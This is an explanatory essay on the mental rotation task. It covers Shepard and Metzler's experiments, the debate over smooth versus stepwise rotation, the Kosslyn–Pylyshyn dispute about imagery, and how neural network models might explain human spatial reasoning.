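# Mental rotation and what models of it show about spatial reasoning in people and neural networks

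## What is the mental rotation task, and what would count as explaining it?

Mental rotation is the ability to judge whether two views from different angles show the same object, seemingly by imagining one turned until it lines up with the other. Shepard and Metzler introduced the standard laboratory test in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971). They found that people take longer to recognise an object the further it has turned, as if they had to turn it back in their heads at a limited speed. The result became the textbook case for the idea that people sometimes think by imitating a physical change. Researchers still disagree about what happens during the few seconds this takes, and some now build artificial neural networks that do the task to find out. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025), Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues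 propose what they describe as the first of these networks to offer a mechanism for the human ability.

### The 1971 experiment

In each trial of the original experiment, a person sat about 60 cm from a black surface with two round openings. A tone sounded, and half a second later a line drawing appeared in each opening and a timer started. Each drawing showed a Shepard-Metzler object, a rigid arm of ten cubes attached face to face, with three right-angled bends. If the second object was the first one turned by, say, 80° about a vertical axis, the person had to work out that the two had the same shape and pull the right-hand lever, which stopped the timer. If the second object was a mirror image of the first, the left-hand lever was correct.

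Eight adults each saw 1,600 pairs over eight to ten one-hour sessions. Half the pairs were match trials, with two identical objects, and half were mirror trials. In half of the match trials, the same drawing appeared twice, with one copy turned in the plane of the picture, like a photograph turned on a table. In the other half, the object itself had turned in depth before a computer drew it, so the two drawings looked quite different. For example, an arm that ran across the page in one might point towards the viewer in the other. The angular disparity, the angle by which one object must turn to line up with the other, ranged from 0° to 180° in steps of 20°.

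The non-matching objects are mirror images because people could have told other shapes apart by a single feature, such as a longer arm, without working out how the two objects lined up. A mirror image has the same number of cubes, the same arm lengths and the same bends in the same order, and differs only in handedness, as a left glove differs from a right one. Shepard and Metzler also chose unfamiliar, meaningless shapes and left out any view in which one part of the object wholly hid another.

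The eight participants got 3.2% of trials wrong on average, and the least accurate got 5.7% wrong. The experiment became famous for two findings about their response times.

Response time on match trials rose linearly with angular disparity. Shepard and Metzler fitted 16 curves, one for each combination of person and rotation type. All of them had a strong linear component, and none had a statistically significant bend.

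The other finding is that turns in depth took no longer than turns in the picture plane. This would be odd if people compared the drawings as flat patterns, because a turn in the picture plane only rotates the drawing, while a turn in depth stretches some lines, shortens others and brings new faces into view. Equal times suggest that people work with the object in three dimensions, although psychologists still dispute whether people mentally turn a picture, a 3D model or some kind of description. At large angles, people were if anything slightly faster on the depth pairs, but four of the eight showed no difference or the opposite one.

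### Slope and intercept

Two numbers describe a straight line. The intercept is the response time at 0°, when the objects already line up. It was about 1 second, and it covers whatever does not depend on the angle, such as taking in the drawings and pulling the lever. The response-time slope is the extra time per degree of angular disparity, here about a sixtieth of a second. Its inverse is the apparent rotation speed, which Shepard and Metzler put at roughly 60° per second. For a pair 180° apart:

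response time = intercept + angle ÷ speed = 1 s + 180° ÷ 60°/s = 1 s + 3 s = 4 s

The 80° pair in the trial above should take about 2.3 seconds by the same sum.

Splitting the time into a slope and an intercept separates the part that grows with the angle from the rest. For example, a person with slow hands has a higher intercept but the same slope. The slope alone does not identify the process behind it, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* describes a rival account by the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter, who tracked people's eyes during the task. They attributed the rise in time to people glancing back and forth between the pictures more often as the angle grows. Even those who accept that people turn something disagree about whether it turns smoothly or in jumps.

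The figure of 60° per second is also a rough average for eight practised people and ten objects, and the experiment doesn't show that it is a constant of the human mind. Individual averages at 180° ranged from 4 to 6 seconds, and the calculation above used the fastest. Someone who takes 6 seconds at 180° and 1 second at 0° is turning the object at 180 ÷ 5 = 36° per second.

Shepard and Metzler tried to estimate how much of the response time was spent on rotation itself. In some blocks of trials, people knew the axis and direction of the turn in advance, but not in others. Knowing this reduced response time by at most 20%, so Shepard and Metzler tentatively concluded that the remaining 80% might be rotation rather than preparation or search. The intercept, which is the response time when there is nothing to rotate, suggests a smaller share. It is about 1 second of the roughly 2.9 seconds that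 match trials took on average, which leaves around two thirds for rotation.

All of these figures come from match trials, as do most later graphs of mental rotation. No rotation can align an object with its mirror image, so a mirror pair has no angular disparity to plot. One could reflect one object first and measure the remaining angle, but that angle would depend on the choice of mirror plane. Mirror trials took 3.8 seconds on average, nearly a second longer than match trials. People typically reported that they had rotated one end of an object into line with the corresponding end of the other, then found that the free ends did not match.

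### Simulation, world models and mechanisms

Judging whether two objects are the same or mirror images does not require rotating either one. In *Mental Imagery, Mental Simulation, and Mental Rotation*, a teaching chapter, Gureckis points out that rotating an object means passing through many intermediate orientations, most of which don't help with the judgement. A person could instead match the objects' parts and the relations between them, which need not take longer at larger angles. Yet in Shepard and Metzler's experiment, response times rose with the angle between the objects, and all eight participants said that they had imagined one object turning and could do so only up to a certain speed. Shepard and Metzler advised caution about such reports. The finding fitted poorly with behaviourism, which was still influential and held that thought depends entirely on language.

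The usual name for what these people described is mental simulation: answering a question by running an internal model of a change instead of observing the change. Hamrick (2019), in *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning*, gives the idea a form that one can program. A mental model, on this account, consists of an internal state *s* together with a transition function *T*, a rule that takes the current state and an action *a* and returns the next state:

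next *s* = *T*(*s*, *a*)

In mental rotation, the state is the object in its present orientation, an action might be "turn 20° to the left", and *T* returns the object in its new orientation. Something must also choose the actions, and Hamrick calls this the policy. It is easy to overlook, but someone who can turn an imagined object still has to decide which way to turn it and when to stop. Gureckis similarly complains that rival camps in 1970s psychology argued over the form of mental images and neglected the processes that work on them. A theory has to specify both the form and the processes, since a change in one can make up for a change in the other and leave response times unchanged.

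A state with a transition function is also close to what AI researchers call a world model, an internal representation that can predict how things would look or behave after an action or change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world in their minds, and finds no consensus today on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some researchers use the term mainly for a compact representation of what is there now, while others mean a system that can predict possible futures from the present. Mental rotation requires some of both, because a person has to recover a solid object from a flat drawing and then anticipate how it would look from elsewhere. Since the "world" is a single rigid object and the only action is a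 turn, this is about the smallest world model anyone could study.

The formula "1 second plus the angle divided by 60" predicts response times rather well but does not explain how people do the task. In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Craver compares such cases to a machine built from Tinkertoys (a children's construction set) that never loses at tic-tac-toe, but whose moving parts do not explain how people play. A mechanistic model does more than predict a behaviour, because it also states the parts and steps that produce it. Craver argues that this is useful in practice because a person who knows the mechanism can work out what would happen if conditions changed. The formula cannot be used to work out, for instance, what would happen if the objects had twenty cubes or one drawing vanished halfway through the trial.

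Craver also distinguishes "how-possibly" models, which describe parts that could produce the behaviour, from "how-actually" models, which describe the parts that do produce it. A slide rule, for example, multiplies numbers by a clear mechanism, but hardly anyone multiplies that way in their head. A neural network that solves the mental rotation task starts out as a how-possibly model, and evidence about people is needed to show that it is any closer to a how-actually one.

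### What the internal representation must keep

A network turns each image into a pattern of internal activity, its latent representation. Write *f*(object) for the representation of an object. There are two simple ways for *f* to behave when the object turns by some rotation *R*:

invariant: *f*(turned object) = *f*(object)

equivariant: *f*(turned object) = *R* · *f*(object)

An invariant representation stays the same when the object turns, while an equivariant one changes in a predictable way. For example, if an arrow on graph paper has its tail at the origin and its tip at (2, 0), turning it 90° anticlockwise moves the tip to (0, 2). The arrow's length is an invariant representation because it stays 2. The coordinates of the tip are an equivariant representation because the same 90° rotation that turns the arrow also takes (2, 0) to (0, 2).

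The coordinates of the two arrows determine the angle between them, but the lengths alone do not, since they are 2 and 2 whether the turn is 20° or 160°. The same limitation applies to any invariant representation, however detailed. Two views of one object produce identical representations whatever the angle between them, so no later calculation on those representations can recover the angle, and nothing in them would make the comparison slower at 160° than at 20°.

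Trained networks don't fit the definitions of invariance and equivariance neatly. In *EquiCaps*, Konstantinou, Leontidis and colleagues (2025) measured how well an object's rotation can be predicted from the representations that different networks learn. They used R², a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Two standard methods that train a network to give matching outputs for different views of an object scored 0.45 and 0.52. Their own method, EquiCaps, which they designed to be equivariant, scored 0.78. So training for invariance removed much, but not all, of the information about orientation. Two earlier methods labeled equivariant scored only 0.50 and 0.51, so the label doesn't guarantee that a method preserves more of this information than invariance training does.

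Equivariant representations appeal as models of mental rotation because they can be rotated directly. Dupont, Bautista and colleagues (2020), in *Equivariant Neural Rendering*, trained a network to convert a single image into a 3D grid of features. Rotating the grid and converting it back into an image gives approximately the picture a camera would take of the rotated object. In Hamrick's terms, the grid is the state and the rotation of the grid is the transition function.

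Mirror trials also require a representation that captures more than distances and angles. Suppose a wire runs one unit to the right, then one unit up, then one unit towards the viewer. Its mirror twin runs right, up and then *away* from the viewer. Both wires have two right-angled bends and ends √3 units apart, and every other distance between corresponding points is also the same. A representation made up only of distances and angles is therefore identical for both wires, and a system that relies on it can do no better than guess between match and mirror. *E(3)-equivariant models cannot learn chirality* (2024) makes the same argument about molecules that exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. Networks that receive only distances or angles between atoms cannot tell the two forms apart, and produce one or the other at random.

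Rotation does preserve handedness, though. If the three directions of the wire are written as the rows of a 3 × 3 matrix, the determinant is +1 for the first wire and −1 for its mirror image. Rotating a wire doesn't change the sign, but reflecting it does. A system could therefore store each object's shape and handedness, discard its orientation, and still answer every trial correctly without mental rotation. Khazoum and colleagues built a variant of their network that comes close to this. It answers directly from a comparison of descriptions of the two objects, without rotating either, and it was right 97% of the time. They speculate that people rotate objects anyway because doing so also tells them the angle, which a system that discards orientation would lose.

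### Tests for a model

Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a model works as people do. Khazoum and colleagues required their model to consist of neuron-like units, be at least as accurate as people, and fit what experimenters know of human behaviour. A good model of mental rotation should pass five tests.

1. It should be accurate on objects that it has never met. Khazoum and colleagues trained ordinary image-recognition networks directly on the same-or-mirror question. The networks were nearly perfect on the objects from their training and fell to about 50%, which is guessing, on new objects that had turned in depth.

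2. It should reproduce human response times: a straight line for match trials, with about the same slope in depth as in the picture plane. A network has no natural reaction time, so the modeller has to decide what stands in for it, for example the number of internal steps at a fixed duration each. That decision is an assumption, and a convenient choice can produce a good fit.

3. It should make human errors. An equal error rate is not enough, because two systems that each fail on 3% of trials may fail on entirely different ones. This test is hard to apply. At 3.2%, each person in the 1971 experiment made only about 50 errors in 1,600 trials. People also differ among themselves: Khazoum and colleagues found weak agreement between one person's errors and another's, and none between people's errors and their model's.

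4. Its intermediate steps should resemble human ones, in the number of turns before an answer and in their size and direction. Response times on their own cannot settle this, since one slow turn and three quick ones may take equally long. Khazoum and colleagues therefore let people turn one of the objects with a thumbstick in virtual reality, and recorded each movement.

5. It should have a stated mechanism, with parts whose contribution one can check by removing or replacing them (ablation). The variant that never turns anything is itself the product of an ablation. Its accuracy matched that of the full model, but with no turns to count, it had nothing to set against the turns that people made with the thumbstick.

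## Does the mind turn objects smoothly or in jumps?

Shepard and Metzler inferred a steady turn from average times that rose in a straight line with the angle, without measuring where the imagined object was halfway through. Cooper (1976) explains in *Demonstration of a mental analog of an external rotation* that if the extra time is proportional to the angle, a turn from 0° to 120° takes as long as a turn from 0° to 60° plus a turn from 60° to 120°. The times would add up this way if the image passed through 60° on its way, but Cooper counts this only as indirect evidence. Other processes have times that add up in the same way.

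Small steps can produce the same response times as smooth rotation. If a person turned the object 20° at a time and needed a third of a second for each step, an 80° turn would take four steps, or 1.33 seconds, and a 180° turn would take nine steps, or 3 seconds. Smooth rotation at 60° per second would take exactly as long. The 1971 pairs all differed by multiples of 20°, so the two accounts agree at every angle in the experiment. Larger steps of equal size would produce a staircase in the graph of time against angle, but if their size varied from trial to trial, averaging would smooth the staircase into a line.

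Response times can rise linearly even when the angle between two shapes never changes. In *'Mental rotation', pictured rotation, and tandem rotation in depth*, Niall (1997) had people compare drawings of two flat shapes that were a small, fixed angle apart in depth, and tilted both shapes together by varying amounts. Response times rose almost linearly with the shared tilt, at nearly the same rate as when only one shape turned. Niall links the times to foreshortening, which shrinks the area that a tilted shape covers in the drawing. He argues that people might be comparing properties that no rotation alters, but perceiving them less well from some angles than from others. So a slope does not rule out this kind of comparison. But Niall found no such effect for turns in the picture plane, where shapes keep their area, so foreshortening cannot explain why Shepard and Metzler found a slope there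 too.

### Rotated letters and a curve

In 1973 Cooper and Shepard showed people a single letter or digit, such as an R, instead of two pictures. The characters appeared at various tilts, and people had to say whether each was normal or a mirror image, which they could do by comparing it with their memory of the upright character. Average times rose from 500 milliseconds for upright characters to 1,000 milliseconds for upside-down ones, according to the abstract on the website of Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for such experiments. If people were turning the characters upright, they did it at about 360° per second. On some trials, people learned the character and its tilt in advance. Irwin and Brockmole (2000), in *Mental rotation is suppressed during saccadic eye movements*, recount that the tilt then mattered less the longer people had to prepare, which Cooper and Shepard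 explained by supposing that people had already turned an image of the character.

The letter times did not form a straight line, however. A slight tilt slowed people very little, and the times rose more steeply towards 180°. Hock and Tromley (1978), in *Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness*, explained the curve by how far each letter can tilt and still look upright. Letters that look upright over a wide range of tilts produced a curve, while those with a narrow range produced a straight line. Koriat and Norman (1985), in *Mental rotation and visual familiarity*, found the curve only for normal letters, and a largely straight line for mirrored ones. They suggested that people often see familiar letters slightly tilted and so learn to recognise them that way.

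If so, people sometimes answer without rotating anything. Kung and Hamm (2010), in *A model of rotated mirror/normal letter discriminations*, turned this into a model in which each average mixes trials with and without rotation:

average time = upright time + share of trials with rotation × time to rotate

The time to rotate grows in proportion to the angle, and Kung and Hamm's results suggested that the share of trials with rotation does too. The average time added by rotation is the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the angle, and the curve starts almost flat. Suppose the share rises from zero for upright letters to all trials at 180°, and the average response times at those two angles are Cooper and Shepard's 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. At 90°, half the trials include a rotation of 250 milliseconds, so the average is 625 milliseconds, compared with 750 on a straight line.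 At 45°, a quarter of trials include a rotation of 125 milliseconds, which adds only 31 milliseconds to the average. Kung and Hamm could model the whole curve using only the averages for upright and upside-down letters.

People also differ in how readily they rotate. Searle and Hamm (2012), in *Individual differences in the mixture ratio of rotation and nonrotation trials*, proposed adding an exponent to the model to capture this. If the share of trials with rotation is, for example, (angle ÷ 180°)ˣ, then *x* = 0 describes someone who rotates on every trial and whose response times form a straight line, and *x* = 1 gives the curve above. People's exponents in the letter task correlated with their exponents in a task where they judged whether objects faced left or right. This suggests a lasting difference between people that group averages don't show.

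Averaging response times for normal and mirrored letters is risky for a similar reason. Kung and Hamm's results supported the idea that people turn a mirrored letter upright and then flip it over, which would add to the response time. A combined curve may then describe neither kind of trial. It is also unclear what the rotation is for. To turn a letter the shorter way round, a person must already know which way up it is, and presumably which letter it is, so the only thing left to work out is whether it is mirrored.

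Khazoum and colleagues cite Kung and Hamm's work in support of a hybrid of continuous and discrete rotation, but the mixture model supports this less strongly than the citation suggests. In the model, people don't turn the letter at all on the fast trials, rather than turning it suddenly. We can't tell from the curve whether they turn it smoothly or in steps on the slow trials.

A mixture can nevertheless imitate smooth rotation perfectly. Imagine someone who never turns an object smoothly. On some trials this person sees the answer immediately and responds after 1 second. On the others, they jump the imagined object straight to a new orientation and check it there, and respond after 4 seconds whatever the size of the jump. If the share of slow trials is the angle divided by 180°, the average is:

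1 s + 3 s × angle ÷ 180° = 1 s + angle ÷ 60°/s

This is the formula for smooth rotation at 60° per second. Over 12 trials at each angle, the times would be:

| Angular disparity | Trials of 1 second | Trials of 4 seconds | Average | Smooth rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 12 | 0 | 1 s | 1 s |
| 60° | 8 | 4 | 2 s | 2 s |
| 120° | 4 | 8 | 3 s | 3 s |
| 180° | 0 | 12 | 4 s | 4 s |

At 60° the average time is 2 seconds, although no single trial takes 2 seconds. To tell this person from someone who rotates the image smoothly, an experimenter has to look at individual trials or find out where the image is during the turn.

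### Testing the image partway through a turn

Six students and staff at Stanford University took part in Cooper's 1976 experiment. They all knew the shapes, which were irregular flat polygons, from her earlier experiments. At the start of each trial, an outline of one polygon appeared for 2 seconds. The field then went dark for a tenth of a second, a blank circle appeared, and the person imagined the polygon turning clockwise inside it at a comfortable speed. At some point during the imagined turn, a test shape appeared in the circle, and the person pressed a button to indicate whether it was the same polygon or its mirror image.

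Cooper could not observe the imagined polygon, so she predicted its position. She took each person's response-time slope for each shape from an earlier experiment and converted it into a speed. The average slope corresponds to about 575° per second, nearly ten times the speed for Shepard-Metzler objects. At that speed, the imagined polygon would turn 120° in about a fifth of a second.

When the test shape appeared at the predicted orientation, people responded in about half a second, no matter how far the mental image should have turned. The average times for all 12 orientations were within 32 milliseconds of one another. At other orientations, response times rose linearly by 1.59 milliseconds for each degree away from the predicted one, so a test shape 180° away took almost 0.3 seconds longer.

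The two results together are stronger evidence than the 1971 slope because they depend on the state of the image in the middle of the turn. People were slower when the test shape appeared at an unexpected orientation, which would not have happened if they had learned to recognise the polygons by features that look the same from any angle. The flat times alone could not rule out that explanation. The flat times also suggest that each person turned the image at a fairly steady speed. If images had often run ahead of the prediction or fallen behind it, the error would have grown during the turn, and people would have responded more slowly late in the turn than early in it.

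Cooper also checked whether people were merely running through remembered views. In her earlier experiments, they had seen the polygons at six orientations, 60° apart. She now added the six orientations halfway between these, without telling anyone. People who ran through only the six familiar views would be 30° off whenever a test shape appeared at a new orientation. At 1.59 milliseconds per degree, correcting for this should have added about 48 milliseconds, but people were not reliably slower at the new orientations than at the familiar ones. They could hardly have grown used to the new orientations during the experiment, since these came up on only 36 of each person's 252 trials, and never twice with the same version of the same shape.

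Cooper concluded that mental rotation is an analog process. By this she meant that it passes through intermediate states that match the stages of a physical turn, and that in each state the person is readiest to respond to the object in the corresponding orientation. Such a process need not involve an image laid out like the object, and it need not be perfectly smooth. Cooper said her results allowed for steps of up to 30°. Steps of 10°, for example, would leave the image at most 5° from the test shape and slow the response by no more than 8 milliseconds, too little for her to detect. She thought it was not feasible at the time to distinguish small steps from continuous motion by experiment.

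Her participants also rotated the polygons because she told them to, so the experiment shows what people can do, not necessarily what they do when they only have to compare two objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the problem of experimental demand, in which people may try to produce the results they think the experimenter wants. Faking these results in detail seems hard, since participants would have to delay each answer by about a millisecond and a half for every degree between the expected angle and the actual one. But participants who wanted to be helpful could have rotated the shape in a task where they would normally do something else. The encyclopedia answers that participants in the 1971 experiment and the letter experiments received no such instructions, and their response times still rose with the angle.

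### Turning, looking and checking

When two objects are in view, people look back and forth between them. Just and Carpenter (1976), in *The role of eye-fixation research in cognitive psychology*, used this to divide the Shepard-Metzler task into stages. A camera and computer recorded every 16 milliseconds where a person was looking. Just and Carpenter assumed that people look at whatever they are thinking about, so that the order and length of glances show the order and length of their mental operations.

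They found three stages:

- Search: people look for a part of each object that might correspond, such as two end arms of the same length.
- Transformation: they look back and forth between these two parts while bringing them into line.
- Confirmation: they check whether the turn that aligned those parts would align the rest of the object as well.

During the transformation stage, each additional 50° between the two objects' orientations added one switch of gaze and 800 milliseconds. That is 62.5° per second, almost exactly Shepard and Metzler's speed. Just and Carpenter concluded that people turn one object in steps of 50° and compare it with the other after each step.

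Their account is less radical than the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of it, in which glances replace rotation, because the participants still rotate something, but in steps. Neither version can explain every slope, since participants saw only one character in the letter experiments and only a blank circle during the turn in Cooper's. The eye movements also don't prove that the turn itself happens in steps, because someone who rotates an image smoothly might still glance across every 800 milliseconds to see how far it has to go.

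Irwin and Brockmole tested whether mental rotation continues during saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make between fixations, when they are almost still. Eight students judged whether a tilted character was normal or mirrored, and on some trials had to move their eyes to a box on the right while they decided. A short movement took about 28 milliseconds and a long one about 91. If rotation stops while the eyes are moving, the long movement should delay the answer by 63 milliseconds more than the short one. The measured difference was 73 milliseconds, and it disappeared when the characters did not vary in orientation. So rotation seems to stop during saccades, and therefore to be interrupted whenever someone looks back and forth between two objects.

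The interruptions are short, though. According to Irwin and Brockmole, a saccade usually lasts 30 to 50 milliseconds when people read or look at pictures. That leaves about 95% of Just and Carpenter's 800-millisecond cycle for turning. Pauses this short would be compatible with smooth turning during each fixation.

*Deconstructing Mental Rotation* (2014) breaks more thoroughly with the idea of a slow turn. It proposes a random walk model, in which a person repeatedly rotates the object very quickly and compares it with the other one. Each comparison shifts the evidence towards "match" or "mirror", and the person answers once the total reaches a threshold. In this model, response times rise with the angle because people need more attempts, so the slope doesn't measure the speed of a single turn. The model also predicts that response times on mirror trials don't change with the angle, which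 a theory of one slow rotation explains less easily.

Eye movements in two experiments fitted this account. The time before people first switched their gaze between the objects was roughly the same at all angles. Only the rest of the trial grew longer with angle, because people switched between the objects more often, made more eye movements within each object, and fixated more often and for longer. Individual fixations lengthened by only about 15 milliseconds for every 60°. If people spent that whole increase on rotation, they would be turning objects at 4,000° per second, which would be practically indistinguishable from a jump. But this figure assumes that all alignment takes place within a single fixation, and a slow turn spread over several fixations would also lengthen each one only slightly.

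### Fast answers at large angles

The imaginary person who jumps would produce the right averages but very odd individual times. Real individual times are also hard to reconcile with a single steady speed. Khazoum and colleagues found that they varied widely at every angular disparity, both in their virtual-reality experiments and in open datasets from other mental rotation experiments. The 1971 report, which graphed averages, did not show this variation. Some people answered correctly and very quickly even at large angular disparities. Khazoum and colleagues consider these fast answers hardly compatible with a fixed, continuous speed, and take them as evidence that people can test a possible alignment by jumping to it.

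The argument works against a fixed speed but is less decisive against smooth rotation. A person's speed may change from trial to trial, and some objects may be easier to turn than others. Cooper's practised participants turned polygons through 180° in about a third of a second, so a fast answer doesn't have to mean a jump. The individual times also don't form the two clumps that the imaginary mixture would produce, and that mixture would have no spread at 0° or 180°.

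Some of the fast answers will be lucky guesses, which remain in the data when researchers discard only the errors. There are probably few of them. Tang, Liu and colleagues recorded 5.2% errors on match trials at 180° in a similar virtual-reality experiment (*Eye movement characteristics in a mental rotation task presented in virtual reality*, 2023). If every error was an unlucky guess, there should have been about as many lucky guesses, or roughly one in 18 correct answers.

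Tang and colleagues' average times are hard to reconcile with a constant rotation speed. Their 32 participants took 2.6 seconds on match trials at 0°, 3.3 seconds at 60°, 4.4 seconds at 120° and 4.7 seconds at 180°. Going from 60° to 120° added 1.1 seconds, an apparent speed of about 50° per second, while going from 120° to 180° added only 0.3 seconds, or about 200° per second. Mirror trials took 4.2 seconds at 0°, peaked at 5.1 seconds at 120° and fell to 4.4 seconds at 180°. These times were much closer to the random walk model's flat times than to a straight rise.

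In *Cognitive Strategies in the Mental Rotation Task Revealed by Eye Tracking*, Eich, Tomshe and colleagues (2025) also found a levelling-off in a large sample of undergraduates. Response times rose between 20° and 60° but were about the same at 120°, 140° and 160°. The number of glances between the objects followed the same pattern. Eich and colleagues suggest that people rotate the whole object when the angle is small and compare it piece by piece when the angle is large.

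Response times for letters bend the other way. They are nearly flat at small tilts, where people can recognise a familiar shape without rotating it. Unfamiliar block figures have no learned upright view, and their times flatten at large angles. Kung and Hamm's mixture, in which rotation becomes more common as the angle grows, therefore does not carry over unchanged from letters to objects. Not every study finds the levelling-off, either. Shepard and Metzler's highly practised participants showed no significant bend, and Negen (2025), in *Mental rotation, perspective taking, and performance profiling*, also found a linear profile for mental rotation. Practice, the choice of objects and the mix of strategies may all affect whether the times level off.

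Response times would also level off at large angles if people turned objects in jumps, since a jump of 160° need not take longer than one of 120°. Comparing the objects piece by piece could produce the same plateau, so response times can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. When volunteers in Khazoum and colleagues' study could move the object with a thumbstick, they typically made one large turn, which favours jumps, at least for turns by hand. But Cooper's results imply that people can turn an image gradually when asked, so Khazoum and colleagues designed their model to allow both.

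## Is the thing rotated a picture, a 3D model or a description?

Whether people turn an object smoothly or in jumps, they must be turning something. Psychologists have proposed three kinds of representation:

- A picture is a flat pattern of points, like the drawing in front of the person.
- A 3D model records where each part of the object lies in space, including its depth.
- A symbolic description consists of discrete statements, such as "four cubes to the right, then two up, then two away from the viewer".

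The picture and 3D model accounts predict different response times. If people turn a 3D model at a steady speed, response time should depend only on the angle. If they work with pictures, it should also depend on how far the parts move across the picture, which varies a lot between turns of the same size. For example, a pole might start out pointing straight at the viewer and swing 90° to one side around its far end. Its tip would move sideways by 34% of the pole's length in the first 20° of the swing, but by only 6% in the last 20°.

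If people rotate a description, the time should depend on how many statements they have to change and check, and it is harder to see why the angle should matter. Garbis (1997), in *Spatial Representation and Haptic Mental Rotation*, objects that people could turn a described letter upside down by swapping the words "top" and "bottom". That should take no longer than a smaller turn, yet people are slowest with upside-down letters.

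### Shepard's parallel process and Kosslyn's images

Shepard proposed that the relations among internal states match the relations among the objects they stand for, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a "second order isomorphism" between image and object. For example, the states that stand for an object at 0°, 30° and 60° should follow one another in the same order as those orientations do in a physical turn. The state that stands for a square need not be square, and Shepard did not think that a small copy of the object spins in the brain.

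Cooper's experiment with test shapes partway through a turn supports this, and so does a result that Tarr and Pinker (1989) describe in *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition*. Shepard and his colleagues gave people a lot of practice at turning shapes in one direction, then showed them orientations slightly more than 180° away in that direction. The response times formed two clusters, which matched the times expected for turning the long way round and the short way. At 60° per second, for example, a 200° turn would take 3.3 seconds and the 160° turn in the other direction would take 2.7. Comparing two lists of features involves no turning, so it gives no reason to expect these two clusters.

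This evidence is about the process and leaves the format open. Stephen Kosslyn, another psychologist, made the stronger claim that images are depictive, meaning that parts of the image correspond to parts of the object, and distances in the image to distances on the object. In the best-known experiment, which Garbis recounts, people memorised a map of a fictitious place, then focused on one landmark in their mental image and scanned to another that the experimenter named. The time they took was proportional to the distance between the two on the map. This fits Kosslyn's claim, because a list of landmarks would have no distances to scan across.

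People can also find things in an image that its parts don't suggest. Garbis cites a study by Ronald Finke and colleagues in which people imagined a capital D, turned it 90° to the left and put a J underneath. They reported seeing an umbrella.

The nature of a mental image remained unclear. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, notes that Kosslyn and his colleague James Pomerantz rejected the idea of a picture in the head but compared images to computer-generated displays on a screen. Anderson saw no difference between such a display and a picture. In Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz's computer simulation, an image was a set of points marking an object's outline in two dimensions. Such a flat image fits poorly with Shepard and Metzler's finding that people took equally long to rotate objects in depth and in the picture plane.

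### Pylyshyn's test

Zenon Pylyshyn was the best-known opponent of mental pictures. Pylyshyn (1979), in *The rate of "mental rotation" of images*, argued that response times could show whether people turn a whole image by an analog process. By "analog" he did not mean continuous, or passing through intermediate states, as Cooper did. His argument runs as follows:

1. An operation is analog if it works through fixed properties of the brain's biology, without using knowledge, rules or beliefs. It resembles a function wired into a computer, which a program can call but cannot look inside.
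2. The speed of such an operation cannot depend on how a person interprets the figure, or on what the person will do with the result.
3. If people turn a whole image in this way, they first obtain an image at the right angle and then compare it with the other figure.
4. A harder comparison should therefore add the same amount of time at every angle. It may raise the intercept but not the slope.

So if the slope does change with the comparison, people are not turning a whole image and comparing it afterwards.

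Pylyshyn defined "analog" so strictly because people might imitate a physical process that they know about. If people took longer to mentally rotate an object they imagined to be heavy, the delay would come from their knowledge of heavy objects, not from the weight of the image. Knowledge could also explain the results of map scanning, since everyone knows that longer distances take longer to cross.

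The second premise is the easiest to challenge, because a complex figure might slow an analog process down, much as a heavier object turns more slowly. Pylyshyn thought this implausible, because the mind would first have to analyse the figure, reduce the analysis to one overall score and then use only that score to set the speed. This explanation also wouldn't show why the speed should depend on a comparison made after the rotation.

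Pylyshyn varied the comparison by asking whether one shape was part of another, instead of the usual question, whether two shapes matched or were mirror images. Thirteen people saw a line figure based on a triangle or a quadrilateral, next to a probe turned by 0°, 35°, 70° or 105°. They had to turn the figure in their minds until it lined up with the probe, then say whether the probe was part of it. Most of the probes that were not part of the figure were mirror images of real parts.

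The slopes differed between figures. When the probe was the figure's outline, the apparent speeds for the two triangles were 42° and 57° per second, while both quadrilaterals exceeded 100° per second. For three of the four figures, the slope also depended on which part served as the probe, and for three of the four it became shallower with practice. The effect of practice is weaker evidence than the other two effects, because a biological process might also speed up with use.

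In a second experiment, Pylyshyn tested four people from the first, using figures for which the psychologist Stephen Palmer had already measured how naturally each part stands out from the whole. Their apparent rotation speed was 121° per second for parts that stood out and 54° per second for parts that did not. Turning the figure 105° therefore added 0.9 seconds for a part that stood out and 1.9 seconds for one that did not. If people had turned the whole figure before looking for the part, the difference in response time between the two kinds of part would have been the same at 105° as at 0°.

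Pylyshyn concluded that people analyse the figure and then turn and compare it piece by piece. Another explanation is that they turn the whole figure more than once. Five participants in the first experiment said that when a first look at the probe failed, they sometimes went back to the figure, attended to fragments of it and turned it again. If poor parts required two turns on average and good parts one, the slope for poor parts would be twice as steep, which is close to what Pylyshyn found. Each turn could still be analog, but this explanation also contradicts the idea that people make one complete turn and then a separate comparison, which Pylyshyn was arguing against.

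### Does complexity slow rotation?

Pylyshyn's results appear to contradict a 1976 experiment by Cooper and Peter Podgorny, in which people mentally rotated irregular polygons with 6, 8, 12, 16 or 24 corners. They rotated the most complex polygons as fast as the simplest. Advocates of whole-image rotation relied heavily on this finding, because anyone who rotated a polygon corner by corner would need four times as many operations for 24 corners as for 6.

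The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cooper and Podgorny showed the test shape only after people signaled that they had finished turning the polygon, so their rotation times excluded the comparison. Pylyshyn's slopes came from the total time for turning and comparing. Extra corners did not slow people down in Pylyshyn's experiments either. People turned his triangles most slowly, though he had expected them to be easiest, and ten of the 13 participants rated one triangle the hardest figure. He suspected that its nearly symmetrical outline made it hard to tell from its mirror image.

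Pylyshyn also had an explanation for Cooper and Podgorny's result. Their false test shapes were slightly distorted polygons, chosen to look equally similar to the original at every level of complexity. This would have made the comparisons equally hard, so on his account people should have rotated the shapes at equal speeds. The explanation works less well here because people finished the rotation before they saw the test shape. They may have prepared more carefully when they expected a hard comparison, but Pylyshyn did not test this.

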